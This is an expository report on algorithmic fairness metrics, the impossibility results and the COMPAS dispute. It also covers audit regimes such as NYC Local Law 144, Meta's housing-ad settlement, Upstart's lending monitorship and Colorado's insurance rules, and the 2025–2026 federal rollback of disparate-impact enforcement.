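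Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, means that, for example, 30% of the people in each group whom the tool gives a 30% risk reoffend. The other two are balance conditions, which require both groups to have the same average score among reoffenders and the same average score among everyone else. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

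Suppose a calibrated risk score gives reoffenders the same average score, x, in both groups, and everyone else the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, the share of its members who reoffend, so px + (1 − p)y = p. If the groups have different base rates, this equation can hold for both only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem applies to human judges as well as software. Accepting near-equality does not avoid the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the two special cases. A tool could still pass every test if the tolerance were loose enough, so the size of the tolerance matters as much as the metric.

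### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict explains the best-known argument over algorithmic bias. COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have received a low-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Other researchers found the scores well calibrated.

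Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that each side was right by its own metric. COMPAS satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. But its false positive and false negative rates differed between Black and white defendants across the range of cut-offs, including 7, the cut-off some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

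In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, the identity implies that the false-positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widens the gap.

Despite that arithmetic, the gap can cause harm. Chouldechova worked out the effect of a flag that brings a harsher penalty. In the example above, if a flag added 24 months to a sentence, people in group a who would never have reoffended would serve 3.2 months more on average than similar people in group b. If a flag instead brought help, such as a place on a support programme, the same gap would favour group a. The base rates are also open to question, because the data record arrests, and police may arrest members of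 one group more readily for the same conduct.

### Which metric the law requires

Title VII does not name any of these metrics. A disparate-impact claim starts from selection rates, so demographic parity is the closest match to its first step. At the next step, an employer may use a validity study to justify the gap. That study is more like calibration, since both concern whether scores track later performance.

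EU law offers even less of a formula. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) found that judges on the EU's Court of Justice usually describe a large enough disparity in phrases such as "considerably more" women. In one case the Court found it enough that women made up 80% of the people affected, and an adviser to the Court once thought 60% would probably be too low. Judges also decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and what evidence counts. The paper argues that legislators intended this flexibility, and that a developer who builds a single metric and threshold into software takes over a decision that belongs to courts and regulators.

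They also identified two statistical tests behind the judgments. Let D be the protected group's share of the people a rule disadvantages, and A its share of the people the rule leaves better off. Some judgments find a disparity whenever D > A, which is a failure of demographic parity. Many others use a test the researchers call negative dominance, D > 50% > A. The tests agree when the protected group is half the population, as women roughly were in the early sex-discrimination cases, but negative dominance works badly for minorities. Suppose a company has 100 white and 10 Black employees, and a new rule harms all 10 Black ones. The company can escape a finding of negative dominance by also harming 10 white employees, even though 90% of white employees are unharmed.

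For these reasons, Wachter and colleagues recommend a standard statistic for courts, conditional demographic disparity, which measures the gap that remains after controlling for some legitimate factor. Suppose the screener that passed 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women was filling two jobs. It passed 60% of applicants for a sales job and 20% of applicants for a design job, regardless of sex, but 75 of the men and only 25 of the women applied for sales. The impact ratio is 0.6, but there is no gap within either job. Whether the employer discriminated depends on why so few women applied for sales. If its recruiters steered them away, controlling for the job hides the discrimination. The statistic gives every court the same kind of evidence and leaves the choice of factor open to argument, as the researchers intended. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023)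 adds that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave the moral assumptions behind their tests unstated.

### Metrics that preserve existing bias

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, sorts fairness metrics by whether a perfect classifier, a model that reproduces its historical data without error, would always satisfy them. It calls the metrics that pass this test "bias preserving". Suppose managers hired 50% of male applicants and 25% of equally able female ones. A model that copies their decisions exactly satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity because it makes no errors against the record, but its impact ratio is 0.5 and it fails demographic parity.

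"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning," by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, classifies 20 fairness metrics listed in a 2018 review by Sahil Verma and Julia Rubin. It finds that 13 are bias preserving, two of them only where perfect prediction is possible without using the protected trait. It argues that a company that relies on such a metric in Europe may give claimants evidence of discrimination, and would then have to justify the disparity. The paper opens with England's exam regulator, which replaced cancelled school exams with predicted grades in 2020. The regulator's algorithm relied on each school's past results, so it lowered the grades of strong pupils at schools that had done badly before.

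The label fits best when the record consists of someone's past decisions. Loan repayment, by contrast, is a fact about the borrower, and a model that predicts it well does not copy a loan officer's prejudice, although the borrower's income may reflect discrimination elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that demographic parity can also cause harm. A bank that enforced it blindly might lend to people who could not repay and bankrupt some of those it meant to help.

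Error-based metrics are difficult to calculate for a tool in use. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so auditors can't calculate a full set of error rates unless the lender approves some applicants at random. Demographic parity requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, which gives auditors of hiring and lending tools a practical reason to prefer it, apart from any legal one.

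### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Accuracy counts a model's mistakes regardless of whom they affect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. Version 1 of a screener turns away 5 qualified men and 15 qualified women, while version 2 turns away 10 of each. Neither passes anyone unqualified, so both are right about 180 of the 200 applicants. But version 1 passes 45 men and 35 women, an impact ratio of 0.78, while version 2 passes 40 of each.

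Multiplicity is the existence of many equally accurate models for the same task. It arises because training involves arbitrary choices, such as random starting values and which of several overlapping features the model relies on. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a developer can often train a large set of equally accurate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity. In the last step of a disparate-impact case, the dispute over how good a less discriminatory alternative must be matters less if one exists that is just as accurate.

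A rejected applicant can rarely find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, because she has neither the employer's data nor its model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that a company defending its model should have to show that it made a reasonable search for such an alternative before using the model, because it makes little sense to call a model necessary if a less discriminatory one is available. That requirement would shift to the company a burden that the 1991 Act puts on the plaintiff.

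*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses the objection that such a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be slightly fairer. It treats the search as an optimal stopping problem. The company keeps training models while the expected reduction in disparity from one more is large enough to be worthwhile, and it can then show statistically that it searched enough. Someone must still decide what reduction is worth the cost of training another model. An auditor should also measure the chosen model on fresh applicants, because the small gap of the best among several hundred models will be partly due to luck in the test data.

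### How data and set-up change the verdict

Even after an auditor has chosen a metric, missing data can change the result. Suppose 40 of the 70 women whom the screener rejected had left the question about sex blank. The auditor would count 30 passes among 60 women, a rate of 50%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.6 to 1.0. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that missing group labels affect the measured disparity and can change which remedy the audit recommends. It proposes nine items that every audit should disclose. It also recommends showing figures for each group, because otherwise an audit could report a narrower gap as an improvement when the model had got worse for every group.

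Lukk found that language models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, using names to signal race and gender. They did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found, but their data for lending and triage were too imprecise to do so.

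The title of Vohra and Ravikiran's paper overstates these results, since changing the format or the wording did not change the finding on race. They did find that models favoured whichever candidate was listed first. That effect was about twice the size of the largest demographic one, though the difference was within sampling error. Their most useful warning comes from a mistake they caught in their own work. In one test, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the names had been attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

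How a model is run can also affect a borderline result. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the model, the records and the cut-off fixed, varied the numerical settings, and failed a model if a gap between groups exceeded 0.05. One language model predicted from census records whether people had jobs. At full precision, it classed 45% of them as employed and failed, with a demographic-parity gap between the sexes of 0.0567. In a compressed format of the kind companies commonly use to cut costs, it classed 54% as employed and passed, with a gap of 0.0417. When the compressed version was made to select as many people as the original, it failed too.

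These reversals occurred only in close cases. For a smaller language model and two simpler kinds of model, the compressed formats changed 6 of the 17 verdicts where the margin of sampling error included the pass mark, and none of the other 43. No four-fifths verdict changed in any of the tests. A large disparity is therefore unlikely to disappear when a vendor changes its hardware, but Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors list the acceptable settings in advance and report the range of verdicts across them.

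### Who turns a metric into a criterion

A fairness metric gives a number for each group, but it becomes a criterion only when someone decides how large a gap between groups is too large and explains why that gap matters for the decision at hand. U.S. federal agencies did both for selection rates in hiring with the four-fifths rule, while European judges do so case by case.

Neither body of law sets a comparable official threshold for error rates, so the people who build or test a system usually choose one. The makers of the Aequitas toolkit, for example, applied the four-fifths threshold to false-positive rates, although the agencies had justified it only for selection rates. Zhang and Chu used 0.05 as a diagnostic tolerance for research, and an auditor who adopted it would need a separate reason to think a gap of 0.06 wrongs anyone.

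The audited company often has the most influence over the choice of metric, because it holds the data and may be the only party able to produce the figures. Wachter and colleagues warn that it could choose whichever metric makes its system look best. They propose that companies publish summary statistics and the factors they controlled for, so that regulators and the people affected can dispute the choice.

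## Criteria written for one sector or one company

Sometimes a legislature, a regulator or the parties to a dispute choose the metric in advance for one industry or company, and occasionally they also set the limit. Four American examples cover hiring, housing advertisements, consumer loans and insurance.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them in July 2023. According to Cen and Alur, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified.

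If the tool selects people, the rules require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. Federal agencies never asked employers for the combinations. If the tool scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

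An employer's cut-off can be far from the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. An audit of the scores will give an impact ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

Merging data can also hide a gap between groups. Many employers buy the same tool, and the rules let its vendor give an auditor records from several of them. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), the city's worked example appears to pool all these records, regardless of job or employer. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at one employer, and 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1.0.

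Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio, although a rejected applicant could use a low published figure in a Title VII claim. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, call the required calculations a minimum set of tests. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits. Cen and Alur add that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

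Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

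Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain this, since a company with a low ratio can conclude that the law does not cover its tool. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how hiring tools in general perform.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other people involved in the regime and concluded that it had failed. They report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

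The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reached a similar view of enforcement in December 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a commercial compliance guide. According to the Comptroller's notice, reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had most trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Applicants are unlikely to complain if they do not know that software screened them.

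The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The city department promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as a warning to employers. Stricter enforcement would produce more published ratios but would not establish which ratios are acceptable.

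### Meta's housing advertisements

The settlement between the United States and Meta, which owns Facebook, does contain limits. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing which users saw housing advertisements, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. The parties settled within a week. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

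The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices and have recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. The actual audience consists of those who saw the housing ad. Meta measures both in impressions, meaning the number of times it displayed an ad, and calculates each group's share. For sex, the "variance" is

½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

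If men account for 50% of eligible impressions and 40% of the ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the smallest share of impressions Meta would have to move between groups to close the gap. Meta calculates a second figure for race and ethnicity, which it estimates from surnames and postal areas because it does not ask users for their race or ethnicity.

The parties negotiated the limits after the settlement, and a letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists them. They set the share of housing ads that must have a variance of 10% or less, and a smaller share that must have a variance of 5% or less, so an individual ad can exceed either limit. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table gives the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority, and the results for May to August 2024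 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Trait | Maximum variance | Share of ads that must meet it | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Every four months, Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It verified compliance in all five reports listed on the department's case page. Meta came closest to missing a target in late 2023, when Guidehouse found that 81.3% of ads with at least 300 impressions met the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%.

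Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Guidehouse could not inspect Meta's internal data or run test ads, so it could do little to check the totals. Besides its recalculations, Guidehouse built an artificial dataset to test Meta's method and found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta must be before it assigns a user to a race. It accepted Meta's 50% cut-off as standard practice.

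Imana and colleagues mainly criticize the criterion. It counts impressions, so Meta could reduce the variance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women. It also counts every ad equally, regardless of how many impressions it has. Suppose 917 of 1,000 ads have 2,000 impressions each and meet the 10% limit for sex, while the other 83 have a million each and exceed it. Meta would meet the 91.7% target although about 98% of the impressions came from ads over the limit. Meta could also satisfy the criterion by showing an ad less often to the group that had been seeing more of it, which would not benefit anyone else.

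The researchers then bought pairs of identical ads, one with the system on and one with it off. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The compliance criterion includes neither cost nor reach. Splitting the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did.

The formula is also weak for small groups. Suppose Black users account for 10% of an ad's eligible impressions, and Meta shows the ad to none of them and spreads their impressions proportionally among everyone else. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, so the ad meets the 10% limit. It fails the 5% limit, but up to 39% of the larger ads are allowed to.

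The settlement and the court's supervision were due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to meet these targets or submit to the reviewer, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to its ads. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no report on ads shown after August 2024.

### Upstart's lending model

Upstart runs a lending platform whose model uses unusual data, including borrowers' education, to price and approve consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that such data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but reached an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.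 No court or regulator was a party to the agreement, and Upstart could decline the monitor's recommendations.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four public reports. The monitor adapted the three steps of a disparate-impact case. It looked for alternatives if a group's approval rate was significantly lower than the comparison group's and the impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the 0.80 of the four-fifths rule. Only Black applicants' approval rates met both conditions. The monitor did not treat this result as proof of a violation.

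The two sides agreed on how to measure the gap and on Upstart's own measure of accuracy, an error score in which lower is better, but disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative may lose. The monitor reasoned that a model's error can't be known exactly because it varies with the borrowers used to test it. For its third report (2022), Relman Colfax therefore tested Upstart's model on five separate portions of its data and calculated the standard error of the average, which was 10 points. An alternative would be acceptable if its average error was at most 10 points worse. The monitor argued that Upstart already accepted that much uncertainty whenever it released a model.

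Upstart wanted to compare the old and new models directly by testing both on the same portions of data, at least 15 of them, and measuring the difference each time. It argued that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would reduce accuracy too much. A bank might tolerate a slightly worse model, but Upstart depends on predictions good enough to attract money from lenders and investors.

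The two tests can conflict. Suppose the existing model's errors on five portions of data are 80, 110, 95, 120 and 95, and the alternative's are 84, 113, 99, 125 and 99. The averages are 100 and 104, and the standard error of the first is about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative. But the alternative is worse on every portion, by 3 to 5 points, so a direct comparison would show that it is almost certainly less accurate.

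Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is worse. But like any significance test, it can flag trivial differences, and a company that rejects every model with a detectable loss will seldom adopt a fairer one. Upstart usually ignores an improvement of less than one point when deciding whether to update its model.

The monitor's tolerance has a different weakness because it is based on the standard error, which describes how precisely someone has measured a model, not how much extra error a lender can accept. The standard error shrinks with more testing, so a company that tests less gets a wider tolerance. The monitor calculated that with 15 portions of data the tolerance would be about 5 points instead of 10, though it thought 5 was probably too narrow.

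Its leading candidate, Model 2, was 4.8 points worse than Upstart's model and reduced the disparity for Black applicants. That difference was within both tolerances, but only just within the narrower one. Model 4 brought every group's impact ratio to at least 0.90, but it was 15.3 points worse, and the monitor did not recommend it.

The monitor also estimated that under Model 2, the number of applicants accepting loans would rise by 3.7%, bringing Upstart more fees, while the expected profit of its lenders and investors would fall by about 3.6%. Under Model 4, acceptances would rise by 10.5% and expected profit would fall by 12.2%. For these estimates, the monitor assumed that the existing model predicts repayment perfectly, but its tests suggested that the model overestimates defaults. If so, some of the extra borrowers would be less likely to default than the calculation implies.

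In another test, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This supports the view that small losses in testing may disappear in use, but the evidence is limited because the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to remove from the alternative.

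Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended a method for future updates instead of recommending Model 2. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger, but mostly limited its newest technique for reducing disparities to ratios below 0.80. It rejected the accuracy standard. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement, and the monitor warned that elaborate testing that rarely leads to a fairer model risks becoming "window-dressing".

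The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It knew of no agency or court that had set a numerical limit on how much performance an alternative may lose, and a private agreement could not produce a ruling.

### Colorado's insurance rules

In 2021, Colorado's legislature went further than New York's city council by prohibiting certain outcomes as well as requiring tests. Its Senate Bill 21-169 bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data, such as credit records and purchasing habits, or through algorithms that use such data. Discrimination is unfair if the data correlate with a protected trait, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds what a reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, including losses and costs, would explain. The statute does not define how large a correlation is reasonable.

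The state's Division of Insurance, which had to consult insurers and consumer representatives, began with life insurance. Its Regulation 10-1-1, in force since November 2023, requires insurers to have a governance framework for their data and models that includes testing for unfair discrimination and documenting the results. It does not prescribe a test or a numerical limit. In October 2025 the Division extended the regulation to private car insurance and health plans.

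A separate draft rule of September 2023 set numerical thresholds. A life insurer would first estimate applicants' race or ethnicity from their names and addresses. It would then run a regression, a statistical calculation that separates the effects of several factors, to compare how often it turned down white, Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. The insurer could control for policy type, coverage amount, age, sex and tobacco use. If a group's refusal rate differed significantly from that of white applicants, by five percentage points or more, the insurer would have to investigate which data caused the gap. A similar test with a 5% threshold would apply to premiums.

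A threshold of five percentage points is a looser test for refusals than it sounds. If an insurer turns down 8% of white applicants and 12% of otherwise similar Black applicants, Black applicants are 50% more likely to be refused. But the gap is only four points, so the insurer does not have to look further.

The Division had not adopted the draft by the end of 2025. Life insurers had to test their models, but they could choose the method and decide which results required action. Insurers do the testing themselves, and neither the regulation nor the draft calls for an independent auditor. They report to the Division, not to the public, so a consumer who wants to dispute a result might not be able to learn what it was.

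### How exact the criteria are, and who wrote them

| Case | Who wrote the criterion | Numerical limit | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | City council and city department | None | An auditor hired by the employer or vendor |
| Meta | Justice Department and Meta | Variance of 5% or 10%, for a fixed share of ads | A reviewer that Meta proposed and paid |
| Upstart | The monitor, under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups | Accuracy loss of one standard error, which Upstart refused | The monitor |
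| Colorado | Legislature and insurance regulator | Gap of five points or 5%, in a draft | The insurer |

Meta's criterion is the most exact, since any two reviewers with the same totals would reach the same verdict. The case that it is adequate is much weaker, because the parties negotiated the numbers without the people who might miss a housing ad or the advertisers who paid more for each viewer. The odd decimals and rising targets suggest that the parties worked from what Meta's system could achieve rather than what the Fair Housing Act requires.

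Consumer advocates had their most direct role in the Upstart case, where two groups helped set up the tests and received the results. The groups could publish their disagreement but not enforce their view. The Justice Department could take Meta back to court, though the department had agreed to limits that Meta then met in every published report. In New York, applicants could comment on the rules before they took effect, but Groves and colleagues report that industry had more success in shaping them.

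Local Law 144 also has a precise formula, so two auditors with the same records should calculate the same impact ratio, say 0.72. Because the law sets no minimum ratio, if the employer calls 0.72 a pass and a rejected applicant calls it a failure, the auditor has no basis in the law for deciding who is right.

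## How nondiscrimination criteria are challenged and changed

The disparate-impact law that auditors apply combines a statute, court rulings interpreting it, federal agencies' guidance, and those agencies' decisions about which complaints to pursue. An employer whose screener fails cannot rewrite Title VII, so a criterion from civil-rights law looks more secure than one a company negotiated or wrote for itself. But the federal government can change its guidance and enforcement without changing the statute, and from April 2025 it reversed its enforcement policy and began to withdraw its guidance.

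### Who can change each part

Only Congress can amend Title VII, and it took two years to respond to the Wards Cove decision with the 1991 Act. The Supreme Court can strike down a provision or change its accepted meaning, but only when a suitable case reaches it.

Guidance is easier to change. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, so the Uniform Guidelines only ever stated the agencies' view of the law, although the Court in Griggs gave great deference to an earlier version. An agency can usually withdraw such an interpretive rule without notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposal and considers the public's objections. Judges do not have to follow the agency when it issues or withdraws guidance, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) they must decide for themselves what a federal statute means.

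Enforcement can change within weeks because an agency's leaders can tell its staff to stop. The EEOC did this while it had too few members to vote on guidance. On 27 January 2025, President Trump fired two of its three Democratic commissioners, leaving two members on the five-seat commission (Littler, 2026). The acting chair still directed the staff. A third member joined in October 2025, and the commission voted to rescind guidance in 2026.

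### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14281, issued on 23 April 2025, directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. In September, an internal EEOC memo instructed staff to close charges based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers in such cases can request a right-to-sue letter and take their claims to court without the EEOC.

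The Justice Department next removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Its rule of 10 December 2025 took effect at once. This went further in practice than the EEOC's change, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI (*Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations*, National Law Review, 2025). Once the government stops bringing these cases, nobody else can bring them under that statute. Statistics on unequal outcomes can still help to prove intentional discrimination.

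| Date | Body | Action | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | President | Orders agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement | None |
| September 2025 | EEOC | Tells staff to close pure disparate-impact charges | None |
| December 2025 | Justice Department | Removes disparate impact from its Title VI rules | None |
| June 2026 | Office of Legal Counsel | Declares the EEOC's reading of Title VII unconstitutional | None |
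| June 2026 | EEOC | Votes to rescind its 1979 affirmative-action guidelines | None |
| July 2026 | Office of Personnel Management | Removes the Uniform Guidelines from civil-service rules | For 60 days after the change |
| August 2026 | Labor Department | Issues a rule dropping its copy of the Uniform Guidelines from 26 October | Before the change |
| October 2026 | EEOC | Sends a rule rescinding the Guidelines' interpretive parts for White House review | None |

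The agencies' reasons differed. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, relied on the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and kept its requirement that hiring methods be job-related and rest on sound job analysis (OPM, 2026). The Labor Department's version of the Guidelines applied to federal contractors under a 1965 executive order, which Trump had revoked in January 2025. The department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) therefore removed that version along with the rest of the order's regulations, and stated that this did not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines.

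Private employers mainly depend on the EEOC's copy of the Guidelines. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warns that such dates are aspirations. The rule had apparently not appeared by 10 November, when Proskauer's *EEOC Withdraws Longstanding Guidance On Criminal History In Employment* (2026) described a separate vote on criminal records as the government's latest step away from disparate impact. The EEOC's Guidelines remain in place until it publishes the rule and the rule takes effect.

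The criminal-records vote removed a more specific criterion. Since 2012 the EEOC had advised employers to weigh how serious an offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved, and to let a rejected applicant explain the circumstances. It rescinded that advice on 28 October 2026 by two votes to one, along party lines, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026). An auditor who had turned those recommendations into a checklist would no longer have had EEOC guidance to support it.

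The EEOC had to consult the public on its proposal to end the annual reports in which large employers count their staff by race and sex. The proposal drew more than 2,800 comments and had a public hearing, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). The commission still sent a final rule for review on 9 November, sixteen weeks after voting to propose it.

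### The constitutional case against the EEOC's reading

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the EEOC interprets them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in its opinion of 9 June 2026 that they are not.

The Office first argues that almost every job qualification screens out more of one group than another, so almost every employer risks a claim. It says the easiest protection is to hire and promote in balanced numbers, which means making decisions because of race. Its main example is Ricci, in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam because the results differed by race.

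The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race unless the discrimination passes strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a compelling purpose and means closely fitted to it. The Office reasons that the government also may not pressure private employers into doing what it could not do itself. On this reasoning, a broad reading of Title VII is unconstitutional if disparate-impact liability creates that pressure.

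The Office would narrow the doctrine rather than discard it. When a statute has more than one plausible reading, executive-branch lawyers prefer one that avoids a constitutional conflict. The Office therefore reads Title VII as using unequal results only to "smoke out" probable intentional discrimination, a phrase from Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*. It models this reading on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. A plaintiff would not need direct evidence of intent, such as a confession or a hostile email, but the facts would have to point towards it.

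The Office makes three corrections to bring the legal test into line with that reading:

- Business necessity becomes a low bar. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores (from the American college-admission test) and high-school diploma requirements count as job-related unless the plaintiff can show that they are arbitrary.
- The plaintiff must show, from the first court filing onwards, that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity.
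- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative would have a smaller disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

Under the corrections, the employer could probably defend the résumé screener, despite its impact ratio of 0.6, by explaining that it looks for relevant experience. A slightly less accurate version with a smaller gap in selection rates would not count as an alternative. An equally accurate model could still count if finding and running it cost the employer no more. If a court applied this test to lending, Upstart's Model 2 would not count either, because the monitor expected it to reduce investors' profit.

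The Office then objects that the statute does not require the documentation that the Uniform Guidelines do, which it counts as 34 items for a criterion-related validity study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It also rejects the assurance that employers need not validate a procedure that has no adverse impact, because they have to measure its impact by race to know whether it has any.

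The opinion does not cover audits for age discrimination. The reason given in a footnote is that the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification, as it does race.

### Replies to the opinion

Three weeks later, Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, who had both chaired the EEOC, joined other former officials of the agency in publishing a rebuttal. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes their five objections, which concern the statute's text, Supreme Court precedent, the burden of proof, the Constitution and automated hiring.

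The group pointed out that the text of Title VII has always banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which sounds like a rule about effects. This wording is inconclusive, because the same sentence ends with "because of such individual's race", the phrase critics of disparate impact rely on. The 1991 Act supports disparate impact claims more clearly. In it, Congress wrote that a plaintiff can establish an unlawful practice "based on disparate impact" and set out the steps for doing so.

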